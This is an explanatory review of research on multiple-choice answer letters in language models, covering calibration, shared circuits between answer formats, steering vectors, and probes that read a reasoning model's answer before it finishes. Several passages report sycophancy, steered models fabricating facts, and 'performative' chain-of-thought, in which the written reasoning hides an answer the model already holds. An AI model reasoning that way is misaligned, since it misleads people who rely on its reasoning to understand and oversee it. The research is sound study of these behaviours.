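A letter can match the written answer and still have a misleading probability. A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its probabilities imply. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gives its chosen letter a probability of 90% on 600 of them and 70% on the other 400. If it is calibrated, it gets 540 of the first group and 280 of the second right. If it gets only 450 and 200 right, its accuracy is 75% and 50%, and it is overconfident on both. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

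ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.50 − 0.70| = 0.17

In practice, researchers usually sort the predictions into ten groups by probability.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the letter probabilities of large base models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions. Calibration improved with model size (the largest had 52 billion parameters) and with solved examples in the prompt. It got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

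They also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward replies that people prefer. These models seemed poorly calibrated, but dividing every logit by the same number, called the temperature, before applying softmax fixed most of the problem on several tests. In the Australia example, a temperature of 2 lowers B's share among the letters from 67% to 49%, and B still comes first.

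*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) likewise reports that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 70B's probabilities. Calibration could also differ greatly between deployed models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when the models gave their answers to US medical licensing questions a probability of about 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time and GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time.

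Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of chat training from that of the chat format, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. They measured ECE on MMLU for base models, for chat models without the format, and for chat models with it:

| Model | Base | Chat model, plain prompt | Chat model, chat format | Accuracy, base → chat format |
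|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 62.8% → 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 74.0% → 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 67.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 81.4% → 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 49.5% → 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 73.0% → 74.5% |

Chat training made every model more accurate but worse calibrated, and the chat format added a smaller amount of calibration error. Gemma 3 4B's calibration error of 0.42 is about what a model would get if it gave every letter it chose a probability of 100% and was right 58% of the time. These results can't be explained by replies that open with "Sure!" instead of a letter, because the researchers had already started each reply with "Answer:".

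The type of chat training probably affects calibration. A base model learns to predict text with a loss that is lowest when its probabilities match the real frequencies, and training on example replies uses the same kind of loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, uses a different kind. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B and finds that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base version and the one trained only on example replies were better calibrated. That comparison used the meaning of written answers, not letters. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also blames benchmarks that reward confident guessing by scoring "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

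Asking a model to state its confidence is an alternative, but the evidence is mixed. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, stated confidence was often better calibrated than the models' probabilities. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, stated percentages had much larger errors than letter probabilities. Those tests asked the model about every option in turn, including the wrong ones, and presented each as the model's own answer. Presenting the same answer as the user's lowered the stated confidence by 18 points on average.

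### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Badly calibrated probabilities can still show which answers to trust. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the example of a model whose probability is always 0.9 when it is right and 0.8 when it is wrong. The model is miscalibrated, but anyone who knows this pattern can spot every mistake. A model that gives 60% to every answer it picks and is right 60% of the time is calibrated, but its probabilities can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

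A common measure of this ability is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Plaut and colleagues measured it for 14 chat models on five benchmarks. They used the probability of the answer letter wherever it appeared in the written reply, which avoids the first-token problem. Five of the models show the range:

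| Model | Accuracy | AUROC from probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |

The top letter's probability was generally better at separating right answers from wrong ones in more accurate models (correlation 0.83), but those models weren't better calibrated. Using the raw logit instead of the probability lowered Llama 3 70B's AUROC to 72.6%, which makes sense because a logit means little without the others. Twenty questions with known answers were enough to choose a threshold, and having the model decline to answer below it substantially improved scores when wrong answers lost points.

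A score can be informative even when the tokens it compares have almost no probability. Guo and colleagues examined a software library that asks a model whether its own answer is correct and reads the probability of the token "True". Its prompt labels the choices "(A) True" and "(B) False", so the Qwen3 models nearly always favored the labels on trivia questions. "True" and "False" together typically had less than a millionth of the probability. The library's score had an AUROC of 47%, but comparing "True" only with "False" raised the AUROC to 86%.

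The same correction failed on another task. The researchers showed a model a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer correctly after seeing only a short note about the passage. The Qwen3 models usually began by answering the quoted question instead of giving a number. Comparing only the permitted numbers gave an average AUROC of 49%. Pre-filling the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised it to 62%, but the forecasts still had a slightly larger squared error than always forecasting 50%.

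## Do a letter and a free-form answer come from the same computation?

A model that answers B to the Australia question may also write "Canberra" when the prompt lists no options. It may reach both answers in the same way, or it may compare the four cities to choose the letter but recall the capital to write the name. The difference matters to researchers who trace a circuit on lettered questions to learn how the model recalls facts in ordinary use, without a list of options.

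### Two hypotheses

Under the shared-step hypothesis, the model computes "Canberra" in both formats. Only the last steps differ, in which the model either finds Canberra's letter among the options or, if there are none, writes the name.

On the separate-methods hypothesis, the formats differ much earlier. Without options, the model has to get from "capital of Australia" to "Canberra". With options, it can start from "Canberra" and check whether that city fits the question, or rule out the other three. The hypotheses predict different results for three kinds of experiment:

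| Experiment | Shared step | Separate methods |
|---|---|---|
| Find the components that matter in each format | They overlap heavily until the output stage | They overlap mainly in reading the question |
| Copy the state that holds the free-form answer into a lettered prompt | The model picks that answer's letter | The letter mostly stays the same |
| Disable or steer whatever produces the free-form answer | The letter changes too | The letter mostly stays the same |

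Each experiment has a limitation. Some overlap between the circuits is certain because both formats require the model to read the question, and Li and Subramani found that even circuits for unrelated tasks can overlap a good deal. The result of copying a state can also be ambiguous. Suppose researchers copy a state from the free-form question about Australia's capital into a lettered question about its largest city, and the answer changes from Sydney to Canberra. The state may have carried "Canberra", or only "capital", which the model then compared with the options. Disabling the components that retrieve "Canberra" is a better test, provided that no backup components take over.

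A model could also do both, for example by recalling well-known facts and comparing options when recall fails. The options-first experiments suggest that Llama has more than one way of choosing, even within the lettered format.

Differences in accuracy can't show whether a letter and a free-form answer come from the same computation. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) reports that on questions about long recordings, models were right only with options in 19% of cases and only without them in 6%. A single method could produce this pattern. Suppose a model gives the right author of an obscure paper a probability of 2%, a more famous author 5%, and three other authors 0.1% each. Without options, it names the famous author. If the options are only the right author and the other three, it picks the right author from the same probabilities.

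*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) proposes having a model answer questions about videos without seeing the options, then matching its answer to one of them. Like showing the options only after the model has reasoned, this can reveal whether the options helped it solve the question, but not how they helped.

A brief search found no studies that trace the same questions inside a model both with and without answer options. Wiegreffe and colleagues asked their color questions both ways, but their patching experiments used only prompts that listed options. The other evidence is indirect and comes from open models, most of them small. It fits partly shared computation better than either identical or entirely separate computations.

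### Heads that represent the task

The best evidence of shared computation comes from comparing two ways of asking for a fact without answer options. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". They applied the logit lens to each attention head's output and found heads whose top tokens describe the task instead of giving the answer. One head in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes words like "cities" for both kinds of prompt about capitals, and words like "companies" when the prompt asks who makes a product.

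The researchers counted a head as a "lexical task head" if at least one of its top ten tokens was on a list of words for the task in at least 10% of the prompts that the model answered correctly. The two styles shared 73% of these heads on average across 17 simple tasks.

The heads also seem to do the same job in both styles. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, so that the average represented the task but no particular answer. They scaled this average up and patched it into a bare prompt, "Japan:". Averages from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while those from a related task, naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect. The heads tended to be less active on prompts the model got wrong, and boosting them corrected some of the answers.

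But neither prompt style lists any candidates, and the model writes the answer's name in both, so this isn't a test of multiple choice. Both hypotheses also allow lettered and free-form answers to share what the shared heads represent, because a model that compares four cities still has to represent that the answer should be a capital. Yang and colleagues' "retrieval heads", which the two prompt styles also share, would be more informative because their top tokens are the answer itself, such as "Tokyo". If disabling them reduced accuracy as much for lettered answers as for free-form ones, that would be good evidence for a shared step.

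Even these two similar styles don't share everything. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study of function vectors, another kind of task representation. It found that models mostly use different heads to produce a function vector from instructions than from examples. So a high overlap in one kind of head doesn't show that the whole computation is the same.

The balance between shared mechanisms can also change with the format. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) studies prompts in which a false statement competes with a fact the model has learned. The competition stayed broadly similar in three models when the prompts were questions instead of sentences to complete. In Pythia 6.9B, however, the change gave the true answer a higher average logit than the false one, reversing their order.

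### Circuits for digits and words

A model that adds 44 and 22 correctly may fail when the same problem is written in words. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) examined whether success in both formats depends on the model using the same circuit for both. They tested 13 base models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,000 addition and subtraction problems written in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words.

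For each format, they swapped the plus and minus signs and estimated how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model's preference for its answer to the original problem over its answer to the altered one. The circuit was the top 1% of neurons. They measured the overlap of two circuits by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in either:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Correlation between overlap and accuracy across models |
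|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the digit and English circuits share about a quarter of their neurons. This is far above the overlap of about 0.005 expected for two random sets of this size. The 0.145 can't be compared directly with the 73% for lexical task heads, because a head is a much larger unit than a neuron and can be important in many tasks.

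The digit circuit also helped predict which problems a model got right. When its neurons contributed little to the answer for a problem written in words, the answer was almost always wrong. When they contributed a lot, the answer was more likely to be right, but far from certain. De Varda and colleagues caution that two formats can use the same neurons without running the same procedure on them.

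Here too, the model has to produce the answer itself in every format. Unlike spelling out the numbers, listing four possible sums would let the model work backwards from the options. The method would still carry over well, because researchers could find the neurons that matter for free-form arithmetic and measure their contribution when the prompt lists options. If a model often picked the right letter while those neurons contributed little, it would probably be reaching the answer another way.

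### Steering from letters to text

Steering provides a more direct link between letters and written text. Researchers build a vector that represents a behavior and add it to the model's hidden states as it runs. In a common version, contrastive activation addition, they start from questions with two options, such as whether to take a quiz now for $1 or in a week for $2. To build a vector for short-sightedness, they run each question once with the letter of the short-sighted option filled in and once with the other letter. They then average the differences between the hidden states at the letter:

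v = average of (h_target − h_other)

h′ = h + αv

Here h_target and h_other are the states for the two letters, and α sets the strength and direction of the push. The target option is A as often as B, so the difference between the letters themselves should cancel out. If a vector built this way also changes the model's answers to questions without listed options, the two formats must share something that the vector acts on.

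Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested this on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj built the vectors and chose their layers and strengths using A/B questions, with a limit on how much accuracy the models could lose on three standard benchmarks. The models then answered 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviors, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how strongly each reply showed the behavior, from 0 to 4:

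| Behavior | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy moved in the intended direction both ways. Refusal could be reduced but not increased, and steering in either direction slightly increased hallucination.

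The vectors did work on new A/B questions, where their average effect was nearly identical to their effect on the questions Raj used to choose them. The hallucination vectors also worked on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, moving the answers in the right direction in seven of eight cases. So they still worked when the subject matter changed, but not when the model had to write out its replies.

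This doesn't show that the model hallucinates by one mechanism when it answers with a letter and another when it writes text. Steering at these strengths lowered average accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 points, although the limit on benchmark losses was 3 points. Such damage could make the model invent more facts whichever direction it is steered. The open-ended test was also small, and nobody checked the judge's scores against human ratings.

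Another study suggests that how the vector is built matters. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) built vectors from written replies instead of letters, telling a model to show a behavior in one reply and its opposite in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, which Raj also tested, such a vector raised the hallucination score from 0.26 to as much as 0.98 on a 0-to-1 scale. Hallucination in written text can therefore be steered, and Raj's letter-based vectors may have missed the relevant direction. But the studies also differ in other ways. Hundia and colleagues required the replies to stay fluent but set no limit on lost accuracy, so they could steer more strongly.

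A full comparison would build one vector from answer letters and another from written replies to the same questions, then test each vector in both formats. If each worked well only in its own format, that would be evidence against a shared representation of the behavior. KAPPA's edits, which rely on probes trained on listed options, also had little effect on free-form answers.

### Why earlier studies tested only letters

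Researchers have often assumed that a steering vector's effect on answer letters is a good guide to its effect on open-ended text. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) justify testing only multiple choice by citing two earlier studies in which effects in the two settings generally correlated. Hundia and colleagues say that one of those studies, by Rimsky and colleagues, found limited transfer to open-ended text. Both descriptions could be right, since the effects could correlate across behaviors and still be much weaker in text. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024) criticizes Tan and colleagues' tests for not capturing open-ended replies.

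Tan and colleagues' own results also give a reason for doubt. Across 40 sets of questions, a vector's effect often depended on whether the target option was A or B, although the vectors came from balanced examples. One set, about accepting a new goal, was easier to steer when the target was B, while a set about self-awareness was easier to steer when it was A. Unlike ordinary letter bias, this affects how far the vector moves an answer, not where the answer starts, so correcting the model's prior for each letter wouldn't remove it. A written reply has no option letters, so this part of the effect can't carry over to it.

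One method for choosing steering layers worked in both formats. Hundia and colleagues ranked layers by how well examples with and without a behavior separated along the steering vector. Trying only the top three layers achieved a median of 97% of the best possible improvement with letters, and 90–100% with vectors built from written replies, depending on which tokens the researchers used. For three of five behaviors, the position of the answer letter's state along the vector also showed almost perfectly whether that answer had the behavior, but the same check was unreliable for written replies.

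The best method for building a vector is also similar for letters and written answers. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared four methods in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Averaging the differences, as in the formula above, worked best on all seven behaviors with letters and on four of the seven with written answers. They built separate vectors for the two formats, so these results don't show whether a vector built from one format works in the other.

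Comparing the vectors themselves wouldn't settle the question either, because two vectors can point in quite different directions and still have similar average effects, even within one format. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for the same behaviors from seven kinds of prompt, some with the answer filled in and some without, and measured every vector's effect on the logits of the answer tokens. The vectors' cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet all seven kinds worked about equally well on average and tended to succeed on the same behaviors. Their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and some were negatively correlated.

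### What training on each format changes

Whether the formats share a computation may also depend on the model's training. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on the same mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. One copy wrote its own answers, while the other saw each problem with five options.

The researchers then tested both copies on general requests from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The copy trained on free-form problems used the word "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the copy trained with options. The free-form copy tended to follow one line of reasoning and check it repeatedly, while the other wrote shorter, more structured answers and considered several approaches early on. Lee, Kim and colleagues suggest that options encourage a model to weigh the alternatives before it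 responds, while problems without options require more exploration and checking.

The format of the training problems affected the reasoning much more than their subject did. A language model classified the reasoning by six criteria, such as whether it worked from details to general ideas or the reverse. Switching between mathematics and general knowledge, with answer options in both cases, always changed the reasoning by less than 0.2 standard deviations, while switching the format changed it by up to 1.5. Averaging the two copies' weights in different proportions generally produced reasoning styles in between.

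These results show that the two formats reward different strategies, as we would expect under the separate-methods hypothesis. But they compare two models on the same prompts, not one model on two formats, and they cover only what the models wrote, not their internal computation. They also provide slight evidence of a shared method, since the copy trained with options kept its habits on requests without options, rather than using them only when it saw a list.

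## Can letter logits show when a reasoning model has decided?

On the Australia question, a reasoning model might discuss all four cities in its chain of thought (the text it writes before answering) and then answer B. It may have needed that discussion to find the answer, or settled on Canberra as soon as it read the question and then written a justification. The letter logits at the end can't show which happened, so researchers try to read the answer while the model is still reasoning.

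### Following an answer through the reasoning

In one method, forced answering, researchers cut off the chain of thought at some point, add the marker that ends the reasoning, pre-fill the start of an answer and read the letter logits. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, a 2025 paper, distinguishes forced answering from adding only the end marker, which lets the model reason a little more before it answers. The other common method is to train a probe to predict the final letter from the hidden states and apply it at successive points in the reasoning, without interrupting the model.

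Forced answering might give these results in an invented chain of thought about Australia:

| Reasoning up to this point | A. Sydney | B. Canberra | C. Melbourne | D. Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. (none) | 55% | 38% | 5% | 2% |
| 1. "Sydney is the largest city, but that may be a trap." | 30% | 60% | 8% | 2% |
| 2. "Parliament first met in Melbourne." | 10% | 35% | 53% | 2% |
| 3. "It moved to Canberra in 1927." | 2% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
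| 4. "Perth is only a state capital." | 3% | 90% | 2% | 5% |
| 5. "So the capital is Canberra." | 0% | 99% | 1% | 0% |

The same data can place this model's decision at different sentences, depending on how "decision" is defined. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses the first point at which the forced answer is right, which is after sentence 1. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the last change of answer, which is at sentence 3. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest single rise in the model's confidence, which is also at sentence 3.

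Brief flips like the one to Melbourne are common. Datta and colleagues made three Qwen3 models answer after every sentence of their reasoning and found about three such flips per chain on multiple-choice questions. After they smoothed out these flips, the answer never changed on about half of the questions, so the model's final letter was the one it would have given with no reasoning.

Scalena and colleagues dropped any question the model got right without reasoning, so they studied chains in which the reasoning did change the answer. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest one-sentence rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This jump came after 43–68% of the reasoning in that model, depending on the dataset, but after only 13–23% in a Gemma 4 model. The text after the jump often contains apparent doubts, but they seem to matter little. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, similarly found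 that paragraphs opening with a doubt such as "Wait" left Qwen3-1.7B's forced answer unchanged 97% of the time when it was already right.

To check that the later text matters less, Scalena and colleagues altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about competition mathematics. The forced answer stayed the same in 95% of cases when they altered numbers after the jump, but in only 61% when they altered numbers before it. The comparison is biased toward their conclusion, though. When they altered the later text, the model could still copy from the whole earlier derivation, but when they altered the earlier text, they also removed everything after it.

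### What an interruption can and can't show

After sentence 2 of the invented chain, the forced answer is Melbourne. But if the researchers sampled 100 continuations from that point, 97 might end on Canberra. The forced answer shows which answer the model would give if it had to stop there, which may differ from the one it would reach if it continued.

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) compared the forced and eventual answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose 90 points in its work on mathematics problems where the forced answer was right, and inserted a sentence saying that the model had made an error and that the answer should be some wrong value. Answers forced immediately afterwards mostly followed this new text, with 64.4% giving the planted value and only 32.2% giving the right one. The eventual answer hardly changed when the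 model could continue reasoning. It was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the planted sentence.

Without such tampering, the forced answer usually matches the one the model reaches if it continues reasoning. Zhou and colleagues ran four new continuations from each of 379 points where the forced answer was right, and all four kept that answer at 348 of them. But interruption alone can also make forced answers less reliable, because the model has to answer in a situation that was rare in training. In *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), forced answers from the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models became worse at predicting the final letter in the second half of the reasoning, even though the models were closer to finishing.

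Running many continuations doesn't show whether a model has decided either. A model that can reliably work out the cube root of 12,167 will end with 23 nearly every time, so its answer is predictable before it has done any work. The test is whether the answer is already present inside the model, and on problems that need several steps it often isn't. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two small Qwen 2.5 models after each step of arithmetic word problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers the models eventually got right were available after the first step. Accuracy was 14% after the second step, 27% after the third and 56% at the end.

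Probes give similar results. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes on 12 kinds of task. In one, the model had to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50%, which is chance, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. On easier questions, the model's early states helped predict the answer, but Xu and colleagues think these states hold a rough impression rather than a worked-out plan.

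### Easy and hard questions in large models

Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers, probes and a reader of the text in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. Both are much larger than the open models that provided most of the mechanistic evidence on answer letters. The easier questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and the harder ones from GPQA-Diamond.

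For forced answers, they applied softmax to the logits of the four letters alone. They trained their probes to predict the letter the model would eventually give, whether or not it was right. An ordinary linear probe on a single token's state mostly failed, with an average accuracy of 32% for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far and combines their states, reached 88%. The same kind of probe trained on random labels reached only 28%, so the attention probe's success came from information in the states. The reader was another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given the chain of thought up to the same point. It was asked to name the letter the model was heading toward, or reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet favor one.

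On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers predicted the final letter well from the start, and the reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. The table shows the difference in rate of improvement between the reader and each of the other methods. A value near zero means the answer became visible in the text about as fast as it became available inside the model.

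| Model | Questions | Probe and reader | Forced answer and reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident of its answer but the text doesn't show it. For example, when asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe had given one option over 90% from the start.

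The contrast between easy and hard questions is convincing for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS. The size of the gap on easy questions is less certain. The reader was instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so some of its delay may be caution. Also, DeepSeek-R1 gets most MMLU questions right, so its final letter is usually the correct one. An early signal for that letter shows that the model can already answer the question, but it may still be considering the alternatives.

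In one of the paper's examples, a question about printing in Python 3, the probe rose to 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model's reasoning took the version number into account, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Treating 90% as a decision would have meant recording an answer the model later dropped.

Changes of direction in the text (backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations) seem to carry some information. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 0.020 of them per step when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 0.045 otherwise. The second rate is a little over twice the first, which is a much weaker result than the claim in the paper's abstract that these changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. Neither the text nor the probe's reading consistently changed first.

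### Answers that a probe can read before the reasoning

If a model has decided before it writes anything, its choice should be readable at the last token of the prompt. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These are ordinary chat models, prompted to think step by step. The questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a sentence about a historical event contains an anachronism.

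The models answered with a letter, but the researchers randomized whether "yes" was option A or B. They then sorted the hidden states by the meaning of the final answer and took the difference between the averages:

w = average state before a final "yes" − average state before a final "no"

As with steering vectors built from balanced A/B questions, any preference for a letter should cancel out, which leaves what distinguishes "yes" from "no". The probe scores a new state by how closely it points along w. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

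| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUROC for the final answer, before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Acceptable behavior | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausible sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst where reasoning helped most, which is what we'd expect if the model works out those answers while it writes. The probe also seems to track the model's answer, not just the correct one. Gemma 2 2B answered only 77% of the anachronism questions correctly, but the probe predicted its answers with an AUROC of 0.997, higher than a perfect detector of anachronisms could have scored.

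To test whether this direction influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added or subtracted multiples of w while the model reasoned. This flipped answers more often than adding equally large vectors in random perpendicular directions, especially in the larger models. Some of the steered models invented facts to support the new answer, for example that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Others gave correct reasons and then drew the opposite conclusion.

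The steering experiments show that the direction affects the answer, but not that it does so early. The researchers steered at every token, including those of the final answer, so steering at the very end may have caused some of the flips. The early answer also wasn't fixed. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but replacing it with misleading reasoning changed 52–78% of the answers about anachronisms. In these cases, the model is better described as leaning toward an answer than as having decided on one.

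The results may not extend to models trained to reason. Cox and colleagues tested only one such model, GPT-OSS 20B. The early probe exceeded 0.9 only on the anachronism task, and even there steering had barely more effect than random pushes.

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) did find early signals that affect what reasoning models do, though it studied decisions to call a software tool, not answers to lettered questions. Before the first word of reasoning, a probe predicted whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a tool, and its AUROC was above 0.9 for both models on two benchmarks. Steering at the highest strengths flipped 11–79% of the choices, while steering with a direction from an unrelated task flipped none. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play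 the song, but under steering it set the volume to 100. The steering continued throughout the reasoning, so this study has the same weakness as the experiments on yes-or-no questions.

### A probe may be reading the next word

A chain of thought usually names several candidate answers, and just before it names one, the hidden state must contain the information needed to write it. A probe trained to find the final answer might therefore detect the next candidate to be named instead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tests for this by choosing points where the next candidate named differs from the final answer.

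They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several candidate answers and had it write out its reasoning. They took the hidden state at the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, using only cases where the model hadn't yet named the right one. From the same states, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another, of the same design, to predict the final answer:

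| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe found it 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before its first mention in the conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the mention, the rate had fallen to 38.9%.

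A weak result could mean that the probe was too insensitive, so Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right candidate to Qwen3.5-4B's states. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%, so the probe could detect a fairly faint signal of that kind. The model could still represent its final answer in a form that the probe would miss.

The same paper has a counterexample. The researchers used an attention probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater* on Qwen3-8B, which answered MMLU questions with its thinking mode on. They tested the probe wherever the next option letter in the text differed from the model's final letter. Both letters were readable, but the final letter was much more so. At one layer, the probe for the final letter beat a baseline of always guessing the most common letter by 62.8 points, compared with 23.0 for the next letter. On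 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5%. The final letter was also readable before the text had referred to any option by letter, so the signal can't have been a copy of an earlier mention.

Han and colleagues don't claim to know why the results reversed. The two experiments differ in the model, task, probe, prompt, choice of positions and use of thinking mode. The final letter is also easier to predict in one respect, because it stays the same throughout a chain while the next letter keeps changing. To separate the effects of model and task, they tested two models on both tasks with the same method, but the probes for the next candidate didn't train properly on the puzzles. They discarded those results instead of treating them as evidence that the information was absent. In an exploratory test, Qwen3.5-4B also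 favored the final letter on MMLU, so the difference between the models is probably not the whole explanation.

The next-word problem doesn't refute the early signals in DeepSeek-R1, because an attention probe can draw on many earlier tokens, while the probe on the puzzles used only one token. But the problem does mean researchers can't assume that a successful answer probe has detected a decision. Forced answering has the same problem, since it makes the answer letter the next thing the model writes.

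### What would show that a model has decided

Good evidence of a decision would be a signal that follows the content of an option when its letter changes, that predicts the final answer even when another candidate is about to appear in the text, and that changes the final answer when researchers alter it. No study here clearly meets all three conditions:

| Study | Tied to content | Separated from the next word | Altering it changes the outcome |
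|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | No, the target is a letter | Not tested | Not tested |
| Cox and colleagues | Yes | Partly, since they read it before any reasoning | Yes in chat models, hardly in a reasoning model |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Yes, the target is an action | Partly, for the same reason | Yes, but at widely varying rates |
| Han and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | No, the target is a letter | Yes | Not tested |

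Testing the last condition requires checking whether the final answer changes, because an intervention can change the next word without changing the answer. In an exploratory experiment on the puzzles, Han and colleagues replaced the state before one candidate's name with the state from before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when they replaced nothing.

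A general drop in performance isn't enough either. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes removing an "answer-commitment" direction from several models. In the most affected case, 55% of answers switched between right and wrong. The effect is large, but the figure includes switches both ways, so damage to the model's reasoning could have caused some of them. A more specific test would be to predict which answer the model will switch to.

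For the Australia question, researchers could run the model with the options in several orders and look for an early signal that tracks Canberra whichever letter labels it. They would test the signal just before the reasoning mentions Sydney, where the next word differs from the eventual answer. At that point, they would shift the signal toward Melbourne, then let the model finish without further changes. If the model chose Melbourne much more often than after a random change of the same size, the signal would be part of how it decides. Forced letter logits could show how the preference develops, but the test depends on the answer the model gives after reasoning without interruption.
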